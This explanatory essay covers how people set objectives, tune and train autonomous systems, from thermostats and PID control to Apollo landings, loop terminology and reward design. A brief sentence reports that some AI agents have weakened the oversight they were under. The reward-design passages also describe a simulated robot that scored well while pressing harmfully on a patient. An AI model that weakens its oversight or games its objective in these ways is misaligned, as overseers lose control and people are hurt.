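# Where humans remain in autonomous systems: objectives, tuning and training

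## How automatic control works and where people enter it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person approving each step. The term covers old devices, such as aircraft autopilots, and recent ones, such as driverless cars and AI agents (programs built on a language model that use tools and take many steps towards a goal). In nearly every case, people chose what the system should achieve, set the numbers that govern its behaviour and, if it learns, arranged its training. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how this earlier human work affects whether a system counts as autonomous, partly because "fully autonomous" has several senses. It can mean that a machine needs no help while it runs, that it doesn't depend on human design choices, or that it picks its own goals. Many machines are autonomous in the first sense, but it is much less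 clear that any are in the other two.

Much of the vocabulary comes from control engineering, and a room thermostat is enough to explain it.

### The thermostat

Control Guru's *Components of a Control Loop*, a tutorial on industrial control, takes home heating as its example. A sensor measures the room temperature. The thermostat subtracts the measurement from the target, which engineers call the set point, and the difference is the error:

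error = set point − measured temperature

If the set point is 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, the error is +2 °C and the thermostat opens the furnace's fuel valve. Once the room is warmer than 20 °C, the error turns negative and the valve closes. The sensor measures again and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to report that a door is open or the sun has gone down, because the lost heat lowers the room's temperature and the valve opens.

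This is feedback, because the result of each action returns as the next measurement. The house and furnace are the plant, the thing being controlled. The thermostat is the controller, and University of Illinois course notes call its rule for turning measurements into actions the control law. Heating can also work without feedback. ASHRAE's *Fundamentals of Control*, a handbook chapter for heating and cooling engineers, describes an outdoor thermostat that controls a building's heat according to the weather, without measuring the temperature of the rooms. The designer presumed a fixed relationship between the weather and the heat the building needs, so the system won't respond if the tenants open all the windows.

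Systems that learn go through the same cycle, but its parts have different names. Hobbs and Li (2023) compare the terms in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the plant is called the "environment", the controller the "agent" and the control law the "policy". Machine-learning engineers write a reward function for the agent to maximise, where control engineers would write a cost function for the controller to minimise.

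### Where people come in

Somebody has to choose the objective and its limits. On a heater, they do this by turning a dial. In Control Guru's other example, cruise control, the driver presses a button to make the car's current speed the set point. Often a single number isn't enough. Francis Doyle, an engineer who works on automated insulin delivery, says in Harvard Magazine's *A Controller for Diabetes* that with diabetes "there's not a magic number", so his system keeps blood glucose within a range, and young children, pregnant women and athletes each need a different strategy. In office buildings, comfort includes heat, light, noise and air quality, and Martinez-Alcaraz, de la Barra and colleagues (2026) note in *Current trends and future directions for addressing multi-domain occupant demands* that the control actions for one often conflict with those for another. Choosing which to prioritize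 means deciding what matters most to the occupants.

Engineers also choose the structure: what to measure, what to act on and what kind of controller to put in between. Cruise control, as Control Guru describes it, measures the drive shaft's rotation rather than the car's speed. A magnet on the shaft produces a click each time it passes a detector, and the controller holds the click rate steady. This method is cheap and reliable, but it assumes that the tyre size stays the same. If the car has larger tyres, the controller will still hold the click rate steady, but the car will go faster than the speed the driver set.

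Then comes tuning, the choice of numbers. A thermostat that switched at exactly 20 °C would open and shut its valve all day, so manufacturers leave a small gap between the "on" and "off" temperatures, and someone picked its width. Many industrial controllers use a finer rule known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

u(t) = Kₚ e(t) + Kᵢ ∫ e(t) dt + K_d de(t)/dt

Here e is the error and u is the command to the valve or motor. The proportional term counteracts the present error, but FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion to a standard control textbook, explains that this term alone does not force the error to zero. The integral term adds up past error and removes what is left over. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing, which gives the controller some anticipation. Different factories use the same formula with different values for the three K's, which are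 called gains. Bad gains can be worse than no controller, because feedback can make a stable plant unstable. Learning systems also have settings that they do not learn, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate.

More advanced controllers shift some of this work but do not eliminate it. In the IEEE Control Systems Society's *The Impact of Control Technology* (2014), Davor Hrovat, Eric Tseng and Stefano Di Cairano describe model predictive control, a method from optimal control, which computes actions by minimising a cost. The controller uses a model of the plant to plan several moves ahead, carries out the start of the plan, measures again and replans. In one test on snow at 55 km/h, they compared it with a steering robot whose fixed PID gains suited asphalt. The predictive controller allowed some error early in a double lane change so that the car could keep its grip and finish the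 manoeuvre. Nobody had programmed that particular trade-off, but engineers had supplied the model of the car, the stability constraints and "a user-defined cost function".

When a system learns, people also gather the data it learns from or build the simulator it practises in, and they may have left the company by the time it runs. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such systems from ordinary software because their behaviour comes from large volumes of data rather than fixed rules.

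While the system operates, a person may supervise it, correct it or take over. The conference paper *Human-in-the-Loop* describes an arrangement for chemical plants in which an operator and a predictive controller share the same inputs to the process. Someone chooses a tuning parameter that sets how much weight the operator's suggestion gets.

People also maintain automatic systems. Sensors drift, furnaces wear out, and a model trained on last year's traffic data doesn't account for this year's roadworks. Someone then has to recalibrate the system, retrain the model or switch the system off.

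### A fast loop and a slow loop

These activities belong to two loops that run at very different speeds. The fast loop is the cycle of measuring and acting, as in the thermostat. Hrovat and his co-authors note that in cars it has to run in milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to take part in each round. In the slow loop, which surrounds the fast one, engineers run the system, compare the results with what they wanted, change a gain, a reward function or a batch of data, and run it again. This is also a feedback loop, but it adjusts the controller, a single round may take weeks, and people have traditionally done the comparing. Design time is the period in which people specify, tune and train a system, and run time is the period in which it operates.

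People can be absent from a system's fast control loop and still determine almost everything it does through the slower work of design. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American F-16 fighters is a clear example. It monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground, and if a crash is imminent it takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g without anyone's approval. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014. The system contains no machine learning and drew on more than three decades of research. Its designers decided in advance what the manoeuvre would be and when it would start, which is later than a human pilot would react, so that it does not get in the way of the mission. They also ranked its requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions.

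The boundary is not always clear. A householder who turns the thermostat down at bedtime chooses an objective while the system is running, and a company that retrains its cars' software every week runs both loops at once. The important distinction is which loop a person's action enters, that is, whether it changes one response or the rule that produces all the responses.

### In, on and out of the loop

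The usual labels for human involvement describe the fast loop. Hobbs and Li consider a human in the loop when the system takes no action without a person's approval, which suits slow, discrete decisions such as planning a trajectory. A human on the loop receives status updates and gives guidance while the system acts independently. With the human out of the loop, the system observes and acts by itself, "perhaps with some initial guidance from a human operator". By this definition, a person may still have told an out-of-the-loop system what to do.

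Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, define "on the loop" a little differently, by the power to override. They compare two imaginary weapons. A person sets beforehand what Weapon A may select and engage, but once it picks a specific target, nobody can stop it, so they class it as out of the loop. Weapon B is the same except that a person has a very short time to veto, and they doubt whether that person is really in control. The human contribution at design time is the same for both weapons, so the labels depend only on the veto.

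Machine-learning researchers use "human in the loop" differently, to mean people who label training data, correct a model's outputs or handle the cases it gets wrong. A system can therefore have humans in its training loop but none in its control loop, and a brochure that says "human in the loop" may be accurate about training but misleading about control. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, advise readers to ask whether the phrase refers to training or to inference, the use of a model after training. They add that learning loops are not there to provide oversight. They also argue that many decision systems contain no loop, because their outputs do not routinely feed back to the sources of their inputs, whereas a robot's motor command changes what its sensors read next. The paper distinguishes a control loop, in which the default is action, from the everyday sense of keeping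 a colleague "in the loop", which means only keeping her informed. A supervisor who receives alerts but cannot intervene is in the loop only in the everyday sense.

### Samad's four architectures

*Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems* (Samad, 2023) sorts human involvement more finely, into four control architectures. Two of them, human in the plant and human in the controller, are named for where the person sits. The other two are human–machine symbiosis, in which person and machine share the work of control, and humans in multi-agent loops, in which many people and machines act on one another. Examples from across the field fit these categories fairly well.

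In an artificial pancreas, the plant (the system being controlled) is the patient's body. In the design that Doyle (2014) sketches, a sensor measures blood glucose, an algorithm computes a dose and a pump delivers insulin.

A pilot flying by hand is part of the controller, since the pilot does the comparing and correcting. In the same 2014 collection from the IEEE Control Systems Society, Diana Acosta, Yildiray Yildiz and David Klyde describe how this can go wrong. When the control surfaces cannot move fast enough, the aircraft responds late. The pilot pushes harder, the aircraft overshoots, the pilot reverses, and soon the aircraft is banking right while the pilot commands left. Pilots often do not realize this is happening and think the aircraft has broken.

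According to *Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021), J. C. R. Licklider borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology in 1960 for a close union of people and machines that benefits both. *Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0* (2024) describes a modest industrial version in which one plant has two actuators (the parts that act on it). A human operator drives one and an autonomous controller drives the other, and both use sensor data about the plant.

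One of Samad's visions of the future is an example of multi-agent loops, in which self-driven and human-driven cars share city streets and every driver and program reacts to all the others.

None of the four names in this scheme has an obvious place for the engineer who chose the glucose range or the one who set the gains. One could stretch "human in the controller" to include whoever designed the controller, but then the label would apply to every thermostat and would no longer separate a hand-flown aircraft from one on autopilot. The gap is probably deliberate, because these diagrams exist for analysing signals in a running system, and the engineers who designed it send none. *New Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control* (Munir, Stankovic and colleagues) calls for a comprehensive understanding of the full range of human-in-the-loop types, but the other two challenges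 it lists concern models of human behaviour and how to fit them into feedback control. Anyone who uses such a scheme to count the humans in a system will miss those who worked on it beforehand.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out the field's best-known scale, which has ten levels of automation. At the lowest level a person does the whole job. Around the middle the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves; one level higher, it acts unless the person stops it. At the highest level the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. The car industry's levels of driving automation follow a similar idea, up to Level 5, full automation. Wilson and colleagues observe that the levels in such schemes usually differ in sequence and initiative, meaning who suggests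 first and whether the machine waits for approval or acts unless someone objects. Critics fault such scales for treating autonomy as a single quantity, but the scales remain useful for describing who does what at run time. A machine at the top level may still be pursuing an objective that a person wrote.

People who accept all of this still draw four different conclusions. Some hold that no machine is fully autonomous. Others claim only that objectives must come from people. A third group expects engineers to automate each remaining human task, and a fourth thinks a machine can be autonomous while pursuing goals that someone else gave it. They disagree about whether tuning and training still need people, whether machines can write the objectives, how many people work behind the systems that companies call autonomous, and whether shaping a system in advance amounts to controlling it.

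## The view that no machine is fully autonomous

People who hold this view argue that automation changes human work and moves it to other times and places, but doesn't eliminate it. They accept that thermostats and autopilots run by themselves. David Mindell, an MIT engineer and historian who used to build undersea robots, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that every apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control" that makes it useful. The wrapper can be thin; in Inverse's *The case for the steering wheel and against truly driverless cars*, he counts the instruction to go home as part of a driverless car's wrapper.

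### Why machines meet conditions nobody planned for

This view starts from the premise that engineers can't build a machine for every task in every place, so they design each one for particular tasks and conditions. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) uses the home thermostat as an example. It works very well in a house, at least until its calibration drifts, but nobody designed it to work outdoors in Antarctica.

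In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon concludes that designers determine how independent an unmanned vehicle is. The task force reasons from Herbert Simon's principle of bounded rationality. What a program can do depends on the information it has, the time it has to compute and the limits of its algorithms, and designers set all three.

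A designer's assumptions about the conditions a machine will face can be wrong or become outdated. Mindell describes James Kinsey, an engineer who wanted undersea vehicles to find hydrothermal vents by themselves. Kinsey modelled how plumes from the vents spread and tried to program vehicles to follow faint traces back to the source. He came to think this was a mistake, because everything he programmed in was an assumption about the ocean that might no longer hold once the expedition had seen more. The people on the ship also had trouble following what such a vehicle was doing. If it suddenly headed southwest, they couldn't tell whether it had malfunctioned or made a decision.

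Finally, somebody has to notice the mismatch and change the machine. In the cruise control example, only someone who compares the car's speed with something outside the loop can see the error that the larger tyres cause. The Board found many examples in recent wars, when troops often learned to use unmanned systems in combat, used them in ways the engineers had not anticipated, and needed extra staff to work around their limitations.

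In IEEE Spectrum's *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century*, Mindell describes full autonomy as the idea that engineers have completely understood the task and the environment before the trip begins, and he thinks they never have.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two properties that are both called "autonomy", and a machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself and do its task without help. In French, a person who can live independently is *autonome* in this sense. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an "autonomous region" of a country.

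The early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, in which people let a machine act freely in situations beyond its abilities. An extreme case is the landmine, which Mindell counts as an autonomous weapon "without a lot of discrimination". Nobody directs a mine once someone has laid it, and it can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

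Designers generally try to increase a machine's capability and freedom together. Even then, the machine can be hard to work with if the people around it can't see what it is doing. Every airline pilot Mindell interviewed said they had wondered of the automation, "What's it doing now?"

The distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness supports the case against full autonomy. Engineers can build self-sufficiency into a machine, but its self-directedness depends partly on what people permit it to do. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine and answer for the consequences. NASA could have made the rovers more self-directed simply by delegating more authority to them.

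### What designers leave to operators

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined what happens to the people who remain in automated plants, mainly in process industries such as chemical production, with some examples from cockpits. A plant's designer may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and try to eliminate him. One of the two ironies Bainbridge saw in this is that designers also make errors, which can become a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She gave no figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish data that were so hard to interpret.

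Her second irony is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves him the tasks that the designer can't think how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a human, and they usually consist of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Automation makes it harder for a human operator to take over. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while novices made it swing around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. The operator will probably have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. He also lacks the background knowledge that manual operators build up. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process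 was doing.

Monitoring is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then it is unclear who will notice when the alarm stops working. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as a thermostat compensates for an open window, until the problem is too large to control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

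Mindell's example of a failed handover is the Air France crash over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the automation handed the aircraft to the pilots all at once. One pulled the stick back and the other pushed it forward. Every beginner learns not to pull back in a stall, and Mindell thinks the crew's manual skills had clearly degraded. He also blames the design, because the software could have used an internal model of the aircraft's flight to hold it steady for a while, giving the crew time to work out what had happened. This account supports Bainbridge's second irony, but it makes the crash harder to use as an argument against automation, because part of Mindell's remedy is more automation.

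The problem outlasted the control rooms of the 1980s. Barry Strauch's retrospective, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2018), examines accidents since 1983 that illustrate the issues Bainbridge raised.

### The Apollo landings

The designers of the Apollo spacecraft's computer initially envisioned something close to full autonomy. According to Mindell, they expected the control panel to have two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to come home. The system they built was much more complicated and gave the astronauts a good deal to do.

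*Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* (Ragsdale, 2019), a memo for planners of future missions, explains how the landings worked. The computer slowed the lunar module from orbital speed and guided it towards the landing site. For the last stretch, the commander could choose among three programs. The first was automatic and brought the craft straight down at three feet per second. In the second, the commander used a joystick to tilt the craft and move it sideways, and a switch to set the rate of descent, while the computer controlled the engine's throttle. The third was fully manual, and NASA abandoned it before Apollo 11 because simulations showed that it was too much work for the pilot. Every landing used the second program, and the programmers eventually deleted the other two to free up memory.

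Apollo 11's computer was steering for the wrong place because its estimate of the craft's position was off by three or four miles, depending on the account. Ragsdale explains that the navigation program that added up accelerations was not running between undocking and the descent burn, so it did not count the small push from each thruster firing. *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) reports that an uncorrected fault in the rendezvous radar's interface took up about 13% of the computer's time and led to five program alarms during the descent. Both problems illustrate Bainbridge's first irony, since they began in the design and the crew had to deal with them.

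According to NASA's 1972 analysis of the flight, the alarms kept Neil Armstrong from concentrating on the view from his window until late in the descent. By then the craft was heading for rough ground around a large crater. At 410 feet he switched to the mixed program, and he landed about 1,100 feet farther along and 400 feet to one side of where the automatic guidance would have put him, with 40 to 50 seconds of propellant left. Mindell points out that the computer was still helping to fly the craft, contrary to the popular story that Armstrong turned it off and landed by hand. Ragsdale thinks that if Armstrong had used the automatic program, Apollo 11 would probably have crashed.

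On the next landing, Apollo 12, the guidance was very nearly on target. The commander took over anyway, to get some 420 feet closer to an old space probe that the crew wanted to visit. He could see where he wanted to be and wasn't correcting a fault. Dust then hid the ground in the final seconds, so NASA gave later commanders the option to let the computer cancel any sideways drift. As the argument predicts, the people on the ground learned from the flight and adapted the machine, in this case by adding automation.

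Mindell also compares Apollo with Soviet spacecraft of the period. The Soviet craft had analogue computers, which were less advanced than Apollo's digital one, yet they were more automated and left the crew little discretion. He takes this to show that better technology doesn't naturally lead to less human involvement. Two space programmes are limited evidence for a general claim, but the example shows that engineers can use a better computer to give people finer control.

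Apollo shows that people made important contributions during the landings, but not that they would always have to. Ragsdale says that many of the difficulties came from primitive computers whose limits no longer apply. The designers had also planned for the crew's involvement. *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance*, a technical report on the system, says that they gave up some fuel efficiency on the approach path so that the astronauts could see the landing site and choose another.

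The Space Shuttle had an automatic landing system, but no crew used it to land in 135 flights. Mindell says the pilots disliked the idea. On the third flight, the system flew the Shuttle down to about 125 feet. When the commander took over, the craft went into a severe pilot-induced oscillation, the cycle of overcorrection that Acosta and her co-authors describe. The incident is evidence that late handovers are dangerous, but it gives little indication of whether the system could have finished the landing.

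### Why levels of autonomy make a poor roadmap

A scale of autonomy from one to ten makes it seem natural to build a machine at level four, then level five, and so on to the top. The Defense Science Board found that the US military services were spending considerable time and money on such definitions and roadmaps, and told them to stop.

The Board thought that the roadmaps misread Thomas Sheridan's scale, which was meant to describe how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment in a mission. The services had turned it into a series of milestones. The roadmaps also assume that a vehicle is at one level at a time. A drone may be following its route without help while one person studies its video and another decides whether to change the plan. Each function has its own division of labour between person and machine, which may change several times before the drone lands, so no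 single level describes the whole drone.

Bradshaw and colleagues agree, and add that the levels can't always be reliably ranked. For example, it is hard to say whether a capable rover under close supervision belongs above or below a crude machine that nobody supervises. They also object that the levels describe how to divide work between a person and a machine, while many of the hard problems are about how the two work together on the same task.

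The Board complains that, in practice, engineers who follow a roadmap concentrate on adding functions to the vehicle and forget about the people who have to use it. The resulting system works well in the expected situation and badly in others, and the military adds staff to make up for the shortcomings. The Board gives the example of a drone programme that was stretched too far. Its planners expected to keep 20 patrols going, but commanders later wanted 85, around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. Some of this was due to demand. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a "law of stretched systems", by which people use any improvement to do more work at a faster pace, so a more capable machine may not reduce the crew needed.

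The Board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers go through the mission phase by phase and ask what the computer should do and what a person should do for each function and each rank of command. Mindell is less hostile to the scale and says engineers should aim for a "perfect five", a system that people can move up and down the levels as the situation requires. The Board would presumably not count this as a level either, but it and Mindell want much the same thing.

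### Is it true of everything?

The Board says there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are "no fully autonomous soldiers ...". Bradshaw and colleagues develop the comparison with the example of a Navy SEAL, who looks highly autonomous but depends on his team, which depends on the rest of the Navy. Mindell used to say that only a rock is truly autonomous, until geologists reminded him that the environment shapes rocks too.

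This is a serious problem for the view, because if nothing is fully autonomous, lacking full autonomy doesn't distinguish machines from anything else. The view also doesn't contradict a company that calls its car fully autonomous and means only that the car needs no help on the road. Mindell himself accepts that machines act on their own for certain periods.

Defenders can answer that the claim was meant as advice to engineers and commanders. The Board thought that the military was making too little use of proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, partly because some leaders imagined computers taking uncontrolled action. It argued that every system has human supervisors, who need to understand the limits its designers built in. Engineers can therefore look for failures at the edge of the conditions the designer assumed, at handover, and among the tasks nobody managed to automate.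 The Air France crash involved all three. An engineer who believes that an aircraft flies itself has less reason to ask what the crew will do when the airspeed readings disappear.

This is a good answer, but it supports a weaker claim than the original. It requires only that current machines fail in places where people must step in. It doesn't show that the amount of human work stays the same when the work moves. Bradshaw and colleagues say that more autonomy requires different kinds of expertise and "not always fewer humans", so they concede that it sometimes requires fewer. The Board expected well-designed autonomy to save manpower. A handful of engineers can design a thermostat for millions of homes, which seems like less work than having millions of people tend furnaces.

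The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that it must be people who notice when a machine no longer fits its conditions. Bainbridge's question about who watches the alarm gives some support, since any automatic monitor has design assumptions of its own. But her evidence also shows that people are very bad at watching for rare faults, so giving a person the final check doesn't solve the problem. When failures develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. She expected substantial human involvement to continue, but for practical reasons that can change. Some things cost too much to automate, and the public won't accept high-risk systems with nobody in them.

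Bradshaw and colleagues also relied on a prediction that, for the foreseeable future, even the brightest machines would be limited in how generally they could reason, while people would supply the sensitivity to context that keeps a system working. That was reasonable in 2013. AI agents have since taken on a much wider range of tasks, including checking and repairing other software, though some have also weakened the oversight they were under.

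Mindell's case is open to the same kind of revision because it rests on 40 years of examples. "I'm not arguing this from first principles," he says in MIT News' *Robots and us*. Most of his examples come from the deep sea, aviation and space, where mistakes are expensive and an expert is usually available. In 2015 he extended the pattern to cars and predicted that fully driverless ones would not be the most successful, but companies now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

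He has one argument that doesn't depend on the examples. He says that a machine operating entirely independently of human direction would be useless. Even if machines did all the monitoring and repair, they would be useful only if they did something that somebody wanted. This argument leaves people responsible for the objective and perhaps nothing else, which is a more modest position and easier to defend.

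## The view that objectives must come from people

Mindell's point that a machine is useful only if it does something somebody wants is a practical argument for having people set the objectives. Others argue for this on principle. They can accept that machines will one day tune themselves, notice their own faults and repair one another, but they think people must still choose the objectives because skill at reaching goals doesn't help in deciding which goals are worth reaching.

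Some control engineers include goals in the definition of autonomy. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, if it can achieve those goals without outside intervention. An airport train, for example, has to carry passengers safely from station to station on schedule, and its main uncertainty is how long people take to get on and off. Antsaklis compares "autonomous" with "optimal", which is also too vague until someone names a criterion, because "anything can be optimal with respect to something". He argues that every autonomous system has goals and some mechanism for attaining them, and is therefore a control system. Antsaklis and Rahnama gave a similar definition in *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy*, and Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025), in *Autonomy at Levels for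 Spacecraft*, build on their argument.

This definition leaves open who sets the goals. The claim that it has to be people needs a further argument.

### The regress

An optimiser scores its options by an objective and picks the one with the best score. A route planner that minimises time compares routes in minutes, and one that minimises fuel compares them in litres. To work out which of the two it ought to minimise, a planner would have to score objectives instead of routes, and it would need a further objective to do that. It could use the company's profit, but it would then need another objective to rank profit against, for instance, the drivers' safety, and another to justify that one.

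Using the objectives to evaluate each other doesn't help, because each plan scores best on the objective it minimises, whether that is minutes or litres.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a notation for the first two steps of this regress. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward, which a learning agent maximises, from the fitness, by which its designer judges the outcome. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes the problem of finding the best reward as

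R* ∈ argmax E[F(A(R))]

Here R is a candidate reward function, A(R) is the behaviour the agent learns from training on R, F is the fitness of that behaviour and E takes the average. A program can search through thousands of candidates for R, but F has to exist before the search starts.

Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward function for a simulated agent, which lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for every time step in which it wasn't hungry. It gained nothing for drinking, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions the researchers tried, the best one penalised thirst. Avoiding thirst was not part of the fitness function, but it counted as a good goal only because it raised the fitness they had specified. More recent systems, in which language models write the reward functions, also need a way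 to score the results.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a similar ladder much earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that the simplest game-playing programs give fixed weights to such things as pieces gained and mobility. A better program reviews past games and changes its weights to the ones that went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours, a checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. The program set its own weights, but people had decided that it should try to win. Wiener compared these levels to Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of classes, classes of classes and so on, and thought it futile to look for a policy that is best at every level at once. He also saw no foreseeable limit to how high machines could climb. This is consistent with the argument, which depends only on there always being another rung.

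The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that the chain of human purposes ends in feeling. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, he wrote that a man who is asked why he exercises will answer that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will reply that sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. Hume concluded that something must be desirable on its own account, because it agrees with human feeling. In his view, reason finds the means to ends that feeling supplies. If an optimiser does only the work that Hume gave to reason, its ends have to come from a creature that has feelings.

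Some philosophers give reason a larger role. Richardson (1994) argues that people can settle even their final goals rationally. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* develops an approach from Aristotle, in which a person makes a guiding end more specific by looking for the version that best fits all her ends. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, describes a teenager, Kate, who wants a career of some kind, decides to become a surgeon and comes to value surgery for its own sake. He thinks a chain of reasons can even form a circle. People want to survive so that they can pursue what they care about, and caring about things strengthens their will to survive.

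These accounts show that a starting point doesn't have to stay fixed. Schmidtz compares it to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind. But his process still needs "some sort of given desire" to start, and an end can fit with a person's other ends only if she has some.

### Two optimal controllers

A small problem from optimal control shows the same thing in algebra. A cart runs on a straight track. Let x be its distance in metres from a mark, and u the velocity that the controller commands, so that dx/dt = u. An engineer wants the cart at the mark but doesn't want to spend too much effort getting it there, and writes this as a cost to minimise:

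J = ∫ (q x² + r u²) dt

The integral runs from the start onwards without end. The weight q is the price of being away from the mark, and r is the price of effort. Suppose the controller follows the rule u = −kx, which sends the cart back at a speed proportional to its distance. The distance then shrinks exponentially, x(t) = x₀e^(−kt), and substituting this into the cost gives

J = (x₀²/2)(q/k + rk)

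A larger gain k makes the first term smaller, because the cart gets back sooner, and the second term larger, because it moves faster. The cost is lowest where the derivative with respect to k is zero, which means −q/k² + r = 0, or

k = √(q/r)

No other control law, of this form or any other, has a lower cost.

The time constant, 1/k, is how long the distance takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. If q and r are both 1, the gain k is 1 and the time constant is 1 second. If r is 100 instead, the gain is 0.1 and the time constant is 10 seconds. If both carts start a metre from the mark, then after ten seconds the first is less than a tenth of a millimetre away and the second is still 37 centimetres away.

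Both controllers are optimal. For a cart that starts a metre away, with q = 1, their costs are:

| Controller | Cost if r = 1 | Cost if r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (k = 1) | 1 | 50.5 |
| Slow (k = 0.1) | 5.05 | 10 |

Each controller is optimal under its own objective but does about five times worse than the other controller under the other's objective. The cart obeys the same equation in both cases, and the algorithm takes q and r as inputs, so neither the equation nor the algorithm determines which controller to want. Someone moving a trolley of glassware might want the slow one, and someone clearing the track before a train arrives would want the fast one.

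In this example, any positive gain k is optimal when the weights satisfy r = q/k². Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved more generally that every linear system whose feedback depends only on its present state is optimal for some quadratic cost, as long as the cost may include a term that multiplies the state by the control. An engineer can therefore find a cost for which even a badly tuned controller of this kind is optimal.

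### Several goals at once

The cart's two goals can be separated. Let E be the accumulated squared error, ∫x² dt, and U the accumulated squared effort, ∫u² dt. For a cart that starts a metre away, E = 1/(2k) and U = k/2, so whatever the gain,

E × U = 1/4

The fast controller has an error of 0.5 and an effort of 0.5, while the slow one has an error of 5 and an effort of 0.05. All the optimal controllers lie on a curve called a Pareto front, where improving one goal makes another worse. A controller that jerks the cart back and forth on its way to the mark lies off the front. An engineer can reject it without deciding which goal matters more, because some other controller does better on both.

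Along the front, any improvement on one goal worsens the other. The weights determine how much of one goal to give up for the other. With r = 100 and q = 1, an extra unit of effort is worthwhile only if it removes at least 100 units of error.

Most machines have more than two goals. A delivery robot that drives faster saves time, but it uses more energy, wears out its brakes sooner and gives pedestrians less time to get out of the way. With four goals the front is a surface instead of a curve, but a computer can still map it and work out, for example, how much energy use and collision risk would rise if each delivery were ten seconds faster. Whether the ten seconds are worth it is a value judgement that depends on what people care about and whose interests count, since the company saves the time and pedestrians bear much of the risk.

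Engineers can avoid weights by setting a limit, such as a maximum speed near people, or by converting everything into money, but somebody still has to choose the limit or put a price on an injury. Even measuring autonomy involves this kind of judgement. Antsaklis defines a system's level of autonomy as a measure of its goals multiplied by a measure of the uncertainties it can handle, and he wants the first measure to reflect how important the goals are. Two engineers with different priorities could therefore rank the same two machines in opposite orders.

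People can also get the objective wrong. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner might go bankrupt from a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. He worried more about a machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Such machines may act too fast for anyone to intervene, so he thought people had better be sure they had put in the "purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a milder, modern example of the same problem, in which a simulated robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm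 with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Wiener's article is often read as support for having people choose a machine's purpose, but he also thought that a person could supply the purpose and still fail to foresee or control what the machine did with it. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and the inference that it must therefore stay subject to its makers.

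### Inferring objectives from behaviour

Perhaps nobody needs to write the objective down, because a machine can learn it by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes some behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it the best, whereas the usual problem is to find the best behaviour for a given reward. With the cart, a program could watch a person drive it to the mark and find that the distance shrinks with a time constant of 10 seconds. The gain k is then 0.1, and since r/q = 1/k², the program can infer that effort matters to this person 100 times as much as error, without anyone having chosen that number.

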